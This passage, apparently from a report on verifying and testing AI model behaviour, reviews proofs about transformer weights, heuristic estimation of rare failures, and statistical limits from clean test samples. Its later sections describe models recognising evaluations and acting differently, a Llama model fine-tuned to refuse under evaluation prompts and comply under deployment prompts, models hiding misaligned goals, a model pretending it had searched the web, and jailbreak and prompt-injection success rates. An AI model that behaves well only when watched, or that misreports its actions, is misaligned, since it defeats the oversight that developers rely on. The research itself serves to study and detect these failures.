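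The softmax step is easier to bound. Suppose each of 1,000 attention scores can move within its own range, and we want the largest possible output. *Vertex-Softmax* proves that the output is largest when every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 2^1,000 combinations. But if we sort the positions by value, those above some cut-off have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, so only about 1,000 candidates remain. The paper also proves that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound would require information about how the scores move together or how they relate to the values.

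Researchers have so far tested these methods on small models. The *Vertex-Softmax* experiments used attention models that classify images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are standard sets of small images. Researchers usually try to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the model's answer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage, and certifying attention was still a separate research topic when *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* appeared in November 2026.

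Ladner and Althoff proved properties of real language models, including GPT-2, but only one layer at a time. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Nobody has come close to proving, from the weights alone, that a deployed language model follows a policy its users would care about.

### Compact proofs for a model that picks the largest number

Local robustness covers only inputs near a chosen input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs. They wanted to know whether understanding a model's mechanism makes such proofs shorter.

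Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Each model has one attention head, no feed-forward network and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers also checked their method on another 604 models with inputs of various lengths.

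All the models learned roughly the same mechanism. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it. Given 12, 55, 3 and 40, the model gives 55 about 100 million times as much attention as 40. The head then copies the number it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

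Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights in this architecture, the number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. The next one uses the fact that attention returns a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all of those, including 12, 55, 12, 40 and 3, 55, 3, 40, then it is also right on 12, 55, 3, 40.

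The remaining 100 strategies avoid even that by finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately. This can make the bound very loose. Let f = 10y and g = z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The smallest possible value of f + g is 0. Taken separately, the smallest values are 0 and −10, which give a bound of −10, because the two minima occur at different values of y. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of g over z into the first part. The first part becomes 10y + (0.5 − 10y) = 0.5, the second becomes z − 0.5, and their minima add up to 0.

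The average results show how much accuracy the shorter proofs gave up:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use a crude error limit for the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 0.0003% |

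The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. It still guarantees correct answers on only a share of inputs. The proof allows for errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, and it does not establish for every one of them whether the model's answer is right. A proof that a model never fails would need a bound less than one part in 16.8 million below 100%.

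Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model's mechanism. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the simple explanation more closely. A loose bound can therefore be a sign that an explanation is incomplete.

### Errors without structure

The main obstacle was noise, the small errors introduced when Gross and colleagues tried to replace each of several matrices in the attention computation with a simpler one. The real errors stayed small when combined, but the proof contained no information about how they combined, so its limit on the total error had to cover the worst case. That limit was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

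The sum of 10,000 errors of size 0.001, each equally likely to be positive or negative, is typically about 0.1, because most of them cancel. Without a proof that they cancel, a sound bound has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10. Multiplying the computation out in full would show whether they cancel, but then the proof would no longer be short. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason for the combined error to stay small. This threatens the whole approach for large models, where errors can combine in far more places.

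Later researchers extended compact proofs to transformers trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and on more general group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), those proofs gave useful bounds, and more detailed explanations again gave better ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations of a model. The main barrier to applying it to larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a replacement network that represents several layers with one set of sparse features. Crosscoders trained with an extra penalty kept a significant share of the model's performance even with only the top feature for each neuron and input, which might eventually make the proofs easier to automate.

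### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Another approach is to replace the transformer with a simpler machine that existing tools can analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted automata, which have a fixed number of states and one matrix of numbers per token. To score a text, a weighted automaton starts with a vector, multiplies it by the matrix for each token in turn, and combines the result with a final vector. If the scores are probabilities, standard algorithms can compute, for example, the total probability of all texts that contain a given word.

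The translation has two steps. The first rewrites attention as a running calculation. For each token, it adds the exponentiated score to one total and the exponentiated score times the value to another. Dividing the second total by the first gives the attention output.

The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the beginning and ending joined together. The number of states the automaton needs equals the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. For example, if the model outputs the number of times "a" occurs, each entry is the count in the beginning plus the count in the ending. That table has rank two, so two states are enough. For a real model the rank may be very large, so Agarwal and colleagues keep only the r strongest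 patterns in the table and calculate the automaton's matrices from those.

The first step has a gap because the running totals depend on the query from the start, but the query comes from the last token. This can be repaired in the paper's model, which has one layer and no position information. The query there depends only on which token comes last, so one could keep separate totals for every possible last token. The repair doesn't work in a deeper model, where the query depends on the whole context.

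The translation preserves the transformer's outputs on texts up to a chosen length. It is exact if r equals the table's rank and approximate otherwise. If it is approximate, a proof about the automaton could support a probabilistic guarantee about the transformer, but not a strict one. For example, if the automaton's probabilities differ from the transformer's by a total of 0.01, a text with probability zero in the automaton could still have probability 0.01 in the transformer.

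The computation is also far too large to carry out. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^10 texts of up to two tokens, so a table that pairs every such beginning with every such ending has about 1.6 × 10^21 entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not implemented the method on real transformers, and they call the table's exponential growth the fundamental bottleneck.

### Heuristic arguments as a substitute for proof

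If a calculation contains 10,000 errors of about 0.001 each, a proof must allow for them all having the same sign, which would make the total about 10. A heuristic argument assumes that the errors are independent until somebody points out a connection, so it estimates the total at about 0.1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that heuristic arguments can do much of what proofs would do for neural networks.

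The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the digits of π as an example of a heuristic argument. If we treat the digits as random, our best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros. We would revise this estimate if someone found a pattern in the digits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that short heuristic arguments may exist for large models even where no short proof does, because heuristic arguments do not need certainty.

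When failures are rare, estimating the probabilities of their causes separately could take far less computation than sampling the failures directly. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The result depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and a sound bound would have to allow for that possibility.

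ARC's main technique passes a description of a whole distribution through the network. We can do this by hand for y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. Their difference is normal with variance 2, so each ReLU averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, and y averages about 1.13. We found this without running the network on any input. In deeper networks the distributions are no longer normal, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants, numbers that describe averages, correlations and departures from normality.

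In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that an algorithm can use a random MLP's weights to estimate its expected output with less computation than sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network made only of feed-forward layers. For random MLPs with a fixed number of layers, each n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

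It did even better on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using the same amount of computation as N samples. For example, with the computation needed for a million samples, it could sometimes estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million event, which the samples would almost certainly miss.

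The accuracy of these estimates is averaged over random choices of weights, so they put no upper limit on the failure probability of any particular network and cannot supply the ε in a guarantee. The method also relies on the weights being random, and ARC has not yet adapted it to trained networks. An earlier project, *Low probability estimation*, did beat naive sampling on small transformers by using their internal structure, but the team has since moved to simpler models to work on the theory.

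Proving properties of trained networks is hard even when the networks are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes a ten-parameter model that identifies the smaller of two numbers. Researchers correctly calculated from a few comparisons between its weights that it fails on about one in 13,000 inputs. The largest model in the collection that they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. For a 432-parameter model that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, they worked out what several neurons compute, but could not use this to estimate the model's accuracy as well as sampling does. Kimi K3 has about six billion times as many parameters as that model.

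The Alignment Research Center's white-box estimation methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the weights are random, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. The challenge's second phase used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, and closed on 17 October 2026 (AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

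Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of limited size has to cover scheming reliably, even though scheming contributes nothing to the model's measured performance.

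In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), the organisation's new executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The plan requires that explanations for neural network behaviour exist, which the director thinks very likely, and that they be not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, to which the director gives less than even odds. Results on trained networks so far give no reason to think the 10% estimate is too low.

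### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the policy and on whether an estimate is enough:

| Question about the model | Method | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer stay the same under small changes to this input? | Bound propagation with branch-and-bound | Small image classifiers |
| On what share of all inputs is the answer right? | Compact proof | Small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks |
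| How probable are texts with a given pattern? | Weighted automaton | No real transformers yet |
| Roughly how rare is this failure? | Heuristic argument | Mostly random networks |

None of these methods is currently usable for a policy on the full behaviour of a frontier model. They are more promising for a small network inside a larger system, such as a classifier that flags requests needing human approval, if someone can define the inputs and the policy precisely.

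A developer can tell that a bound is too loose by comparing it with the worst case found in testing. Suppose the policy for the two-input network is y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a limit of 2, but no test produces more than 1. The gap suggests that the bound is too loose, and splitting the inputs confirms this by lowering the limit below 1.5. If the limit had stayed high while test results kept getting closer to it, the developer should have suspected that the network violates the policy. Some bounds are obviously useless without any testing, such as a guarantee of at least 0.0003% accuracy when guessing at random among 64 numbers gives 1.6%.

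### Training a model so that it is easier to verify

Training can greatly reduce the computation a proof needs. If it fixes the signs of 20 of 30 undecided ReLUs, branch-and-bound has at most 1,024 cases to examine instead of about a billion. Ladner and Althoff's retrained autoencoder, with its 90% lower bound, is a real example of how much training can help.

The most direct method limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constraint. If each score can change by at most 1 when the input moves by a distance of 1, and the top score leads by 2, then no input change smaller than 1 can alter the answer. The proof takes one line, but the limits multiply from layer to layer, so a limit of 1.1 on each of 93 layers allows the output to change about 7,000 times as fast as the input.

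Agarwal and colleagues also argue that such constraints suppress the sharp attention that makes transformers useful. For example, the model that picks the largest number works because it gives each number 3.4 times as much attention as the one below. If a constraint reduced the rise in score from 1.24 to 0.1 per step, that ratio would fall to 1.1. The model would then be easier to verify but much worse at its task, because it would blend 55 with 54 instead of picking the larger.

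ARC hopes to eventually train models directly against its estimates of rare failures, so that training could account for a catastrophe that never appears in any sample. *Competing with sampling* suggests that finding the necessary explanation might take as much compute as training the model. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but the method did no better than ordinary training.

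## Drawing conclusions from tests and samples

Nobody can yet use a frontier model's weights to prove how it will behave, so developers mostly judge models by testing them. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no test, and no other evidence, can ever show that a model is aligned. Statistics supports the less sweeping conclusion that testing a random sample of uses can establish an upper limit on how often a system fails, but only for use that resembles the sample.

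### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

Arvan published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in January 2025 in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. People can put a language model into an unlimited number of situations, but researchers can observe it in only a few. Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Until that date, both functions fit every observation equally well.

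The date has now passed without incident, which rules out that function, but anyone can write the same function with a later date. Infinitely many functions fit any finite record of good behaviour and go wrong afterwards. Arvan infers that nobody can establish which function a model has learned. He also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because the misaligned functions vastly outnumber the aligned ones.

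The argument adapts two well-known puzzles. Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and is examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant plus and not quus.

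Goodman's puzzle matters more for a guarantee, because a guarantee concerns a model's outputs and doesn't depend on what the model means by a word. The weights and the sampler fix the probability of every reply to "68 + 57", whether or not anyone has asked. A model with fixed weights also has no clock, so it can react to a date only if its input contains the date or a clue to it. A tester can therefore type in a later date and see what happens. But nobody can try every trigger, and some triggers, such as real control of a power grid, are hard to fake.

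### Three replies and Arvan's answer

If the argument applied to all evidence, people could not trust the divider in a computer's processor either. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10²² years. Countless faulty dividers would pass any feasible set of tests. Intel learned this in 1994, when a flaw in the Pentium's divider led to a recall that cost $475 million. The company then turned to formal verification, which proves facts about a circuit's design. Arvan is right that testing alone could not have shown that the divider was correct, but engineers could also use evidence from its design.

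The same kind of evidence exists for models, because anyone with white-box access can read the weights. Arvan replies that research on a model's internals is no better than testing, since researchers still observe only a tiny subset of situations. That objection is fair for labels that researchers assign by watching neurons respond to sample texts, but it doesn't apply to a proof from the weights. The proof about three features in two neurons covers infinitely many untested inputs and rules out a function that behaves differently on even one of them. However, nobody has such a proof for a frontier model.

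The third reply is that training favours some functions over others. Researchers call these preferences inductive biases. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) notes that good test results leave many harmful functions open only when there are no such biases. The number of possible functions doesn't determine how probable they are. Suppose we give "always tell the truth" a probability of 1/2, and the functions that start lying after one year, two years, three years and so on probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. There are infinitely many lying functions, but their probabilities add up to only 1/2. If ten of those dates pass without a lie, the probability of the honest function rises to about 99.9%.

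Those starting probabilities are invented, and the real ones depend on what training tends to produce. A defender of Arvan can answer that we can assume simplicity in nature but not in trained models, because training can have complicated, unintended effects. Arvan adds that models learn to reason strategically, and that a model with misaligned goals does best by hiding them.

This answer is somewhat persuasive because a harmful function can also be simple. "Behave well during tests" is two words longer than "behave well", and training rewards both equally if it evaluates behavior only in tests. Whether training produces models that behave well only during tests is an empirical question that counting possible functions does not answer.

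### Systems that behavioural tests cannot tell apart

Santos-Grueiro states the problem with behavioural tests as a theorem with three assumptions. First, the evaluator observes behaviour in only finitely many situations. Second, a model may respond to a signal that differs between tests and deployment, such as the wording of the system prompt. Third, two models exist that behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no such test can tell the two models apart.

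The probability of any test record is a product of factors for the evaluator's inputs and factors for the model's responses. The evaluator's factors are the same for both models, and the response factors are the same by assumption. Every record therefore has the same probability under both models, so no method of telling them apart from the records can do better than guessing.

The third assumption already assumes most of the conclusion. The theorem does not show that training would ever produce the second model. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result and that tests remain useful for finding failures. Neither the theorem nor Agarwal's argument about queries limits what a white-box verifier can do.

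A simulation shows how large the hidden difference can be. Two software agents had to cross a bridge over lava, and the bridge had visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. The first agent avoided the lava in every layout. The second took the safe path if it saw guardrails and a risky shortcut if it didn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. Santos-Grueiro then removed the guardrails from half of the layouts, and the first agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

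Santos-Grueiro also built a language model of this kind by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The model learned to print a label meaning "refuse" after a system prompt that announced an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" after one that announced deployment. On new requests it chose the right label every time. Santos-Grueiro then tested it on 2,880 cases with reworded system prompts, half of which announced deployment. The model printed "comply" only once, though two-thirds of its replies contained neither label. A tester who tried only these rewordings would have seen almost no sign that the model could print "comply", although the original wording reliably made it do so. Because the difference in behaviour was trained in deliberately, the experiment proves that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training creates one.

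Another result in the same paper is more useful to someone designing tests. A model can behave differently in deployment only if its input there is different. Let I be the mutual information between the input and the setting, which measures how much the input reveals about whether it comes from a test. It is 0 if tests look exactly like real use and about 0.69 if the input always gives the test away. Then

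difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I),

where the difference is the total variation distance between what the model does in tests and in deployment. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1, so a failure with a true rate of 1% in tests could have a rate of up to 11% in real use. At 0.69 the formula gives more than 1, which is no limit at all. To show that the two rates differ by at most one in a million, a developer would need I to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³, which no realistic number of conversations could establish.

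### Models that recognise tests

Current tests are far from resembling real use. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic's technical report on the model, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, later measured the problem at OpenAI. They showed finished GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate run of the same model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the conversations for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test.

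| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% |

The model often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In the tests for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), it could identify every conversation as a test when asked, but had mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. This ability does not show that the model thought about being tested while it worked, but rarely mentioning a test is also weak evidence that a model was unaware of it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such rates as only a lower bound.

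The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might be harder to detect. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong test awareness as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model.

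A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. Anthropic found some evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to say it suspected a test, it in some cases misbehaved more in scenarios designed to tempt it. But such changes may affect the model's behaviour directly, rather than by changing its beliefs about the test.

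In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) separated models' voiced awareness of being tested from their refusal of harmful requests. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of a model's reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values cut the rate of voiced awareness, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, to at most 1.4%. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs that had never mentioned a test. The voiced text accounted for only 4–10% of that fall. Restoring the neurons' direct contribution to refusal brought back about half of the lost refusals, while voiced awareness stayed low.

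Experiments that suppress test awareness may therefore overstate how much of models' good behaviour comes from suspecting a test. Given these experiments, developers still cannot assume that models will behave in deployment as they do in tests. A model that recognises a test may also guess wrongly what the test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test and concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Its score would then make it look worse than it ordinarily behaves.

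The ability to distinguish tests from real use seems to appear early. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open models and found that the base versions of Olmo already represented this difference internally, before any training as an assistant. Feng and colleagues found that Olmo 3's output mentioned the possibility of being tested much more often after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and lists test awareness among the limitations.

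### The limit that clean samples give

Suppose for now that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that testers draw conversations at random from the ones it will actually handle. Let p be the true probability that a conversation contains a failure. The probability that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit at 95% confidence, we look for the value of p at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

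(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean samples | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
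| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the sample can't establish that. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples. At 99.9% confidence the limit is 6.9/n, so a little over twice as many samples give the same limit with a fiftieth of the risk of being wrong. Lowering the limit takes many more, because each halving doubles the number of clean samples needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean samples, and a single failure along the way means the developer needs still more.

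The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many developers used it on random samples, at most 5% of them would report a limit below their system's true failure rate. The figure does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being safe.

Several common practices make the effective sample size smaller than the number of replies tested. A developer who draws 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has a million replies, but if each prompt either always fails or never does, they contain no more information than 1,000 samples. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. If the checker catches only half of the failures, a clean report from n samples allows a true rate of 6/n. And if developers retrain a model on the failures they found and then run the same prompts again, a clean result may show only that the model has learned those prompts, so they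 need a fresh sample for the formula to apply.

### Clopper–Pearson intervals and a search for harmful replies

When a sample contains failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower and an upper limit on the failure rate. For k failures in n samples at 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of k or more is 2.5%. Four failures in 1,000 samples give an interval from about 0.11% to 1.02%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than 3/n because only half of the 5% applies to the upper limit.

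Nazeri and colleagues calculated these intervals for single prompts and compared them with the lower bounds from their search of the tree of possible replies. At each step, the search extends the partial reply that scores best on a combination of its probability and how closely the model's internal vectors point in a direction typical of harmful replies. It stops extending a reply once a checker flags it.

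Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. These are the results at a temperature of 1.0, with the sampler restricted to the 20 most probable tokens:

| Request | Model | Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 0 to 0.284 | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 0.052 | 4.08 × 10⁻⁷ |
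| Software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 0.092 | 4.31 × 10⁻⁸ |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 0.119 | 1.76 × 10⁻⁸ |

Sampling never produced a flagged reply, so it could not show that one was possible. Its upper limits were also very loose, since 1,000 tokens are enough for only 11 replies in the first row. The search proved that each of these models could produce a flagged reply. In one experiment, it found a token that led the model into harmful replies whenever the sampler picked it, but the token was so unlikely that ordinary sampling would almost never have found it.

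The policy in the first three rows was only a list of three terms, and the checker flagged any reply that contained one of them. One flagged reply warned that hacking is illegal before naming a common networking tool. The bounds therefore prove that the models can break the word-list policy, but a person might not consider every flagged reply harmful.

None of these lower bounds can certify safety. With Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.2, the search found nothing and returned zero, which is compatible with any failure rate. In principle, a search could also prove an upper limit by collecting complete harmless replies. If those replies have a total probability of q, the failure rate p cannot exceed 1 − q. Proving that p is below one in a million would therefore require harmless replies with a total probability of more than 99.9999%. This could work for a model that answers in a word or two. But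 if the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most probable 100-token reply has a probability of only about 0.00003.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures with far fewer samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random inputs. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

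The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that are more likely to cause the failure and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model fails only when the first token is one that appears there in one input in a million. A tester can draw inputs so that half of them start with that token. About 500 out of 1,000 draws will then fail, and each failure counts as only 0.000002 of a failure, because such inputs are 500,000 times more common in the test than in ordinary use. The average is one in a million, which is the correct failure rate. However, the tester has to find the trigger first. If the search misses a second trigger, the estimate will usually be too low.

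The second approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the failure. Its most developed version splits the model's final internal vector for each input into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token.

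Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding a failing input, and developers who can find such inputs can already train the model on them.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the earlier comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. They also propose a method that approaches a rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of eight thresholds, the probability of passing all eight is 10⁻⁸, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The method moves through the model's internal vectors instead of through texts.

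On models of the same small sizes, the staged method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A cautious auditor might prefer that, but the extrapolation does not give an upper bound, since it can still underestimate the probability of the failure that matters. The staged method has no guarantee either, because it relies on a fitted description of the model's internal vectors.

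Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study much larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a bad reply, measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows, and extend that trend to the number of queries expected in deployment. A developer can use this forecast to learn that a model with a clean test record will probably fail at scale. The method works only if the trend continues, and it does not account for triggers unlike any of the test queries.

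Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead apply importance sampling to replies, drawing them from unsafe versions of a model and reweighting them. According to Nazeri and colleagues, all these methods give empirical estimates without a proof of accuracy. The methods help a developer decide where to look for failures, but none can supply the ε in a guarantee.

### When use stops resembling the sample

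Every upper limit from sampling assumes that the system will meet the same mix of inputs in use as in the sample and will behave the same way. The best evidence on how well this assumption holds comes from Williams and colleagues, who replayed real conversations to forecast how OpenAI's next model would behave. They took the openings of conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, as the table of test recognition shows.

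Across several GPT-5 releases, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 comparisons where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right. The predicted rates were less reliable. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live product. A confidence interval would not have accounted for those differences, because it covers only random sampling error.

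A developer can still put an upper limit on the failure rate in use if they can limit how much the mix of inputs will change. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the sample, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the sample, provided the model responds to each input the same way. With no failures in a million samples and k = 10, the upper limit rises from 3 to 30 failures in a million.

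This way of limiting k fails if someone is attacking the model. Suppose a model fails on a single prompt that makes up one in a billion ordinary queries. A million random samples will almost certainly miss it, and the limit of 3 in a million will be correct for ordinary use. But someone who finds the prompt can send it as often as they like. If it becomes one query in 1,000, k is a million and the limit is useless. Wu and Hilton study rare outputs for this reason, noting that jailbreaks can make rare inputs common.

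Tests against attackers are more relevant here than random samples, but a high average pass rate does not mean that a persistent attacker is likely to fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its automated tests. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also reports a stricter measure, in which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within an attacker's budget. This measure is closer to the real threat, but it covers only the attackers OpenAI used in its tests.

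## Enforcing guarantees outside the model

Neither testing nor any proof yet available can show that a frontier model will never approve a fraudulent payment. But because the model acts only through other programs, a developer can still guarantee some properties of the deployed system. If the program that sends payments refuses every transfer above $5,000, no prompt can make the model send a $6,000 transfer through it. Proving this requires verifying only the payment program, which may be short enough to verify, and the proof holds whatever the model's weights are.

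### Constraining the form of the output

Constrained decoding, which can keep a password out of every reply, can also enforce a grammar, such as the rules of JSON. A parser tracks the reply's position in the grammar and works out which tokens could come next, and the decoder blocks the rest. After a field name, for example, JSON allows only a space or a colon. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that enforces a developer's chosen format this way, though each supports only part of the standard language for describing JSON formats.

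*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this works. The sampler can draw only tokens that leave the text as a possible beginning of some valid output, so a reply that ends by itself is valid, for any weights and any prompt. The proof doesn't show that the reply will end within the length limit.

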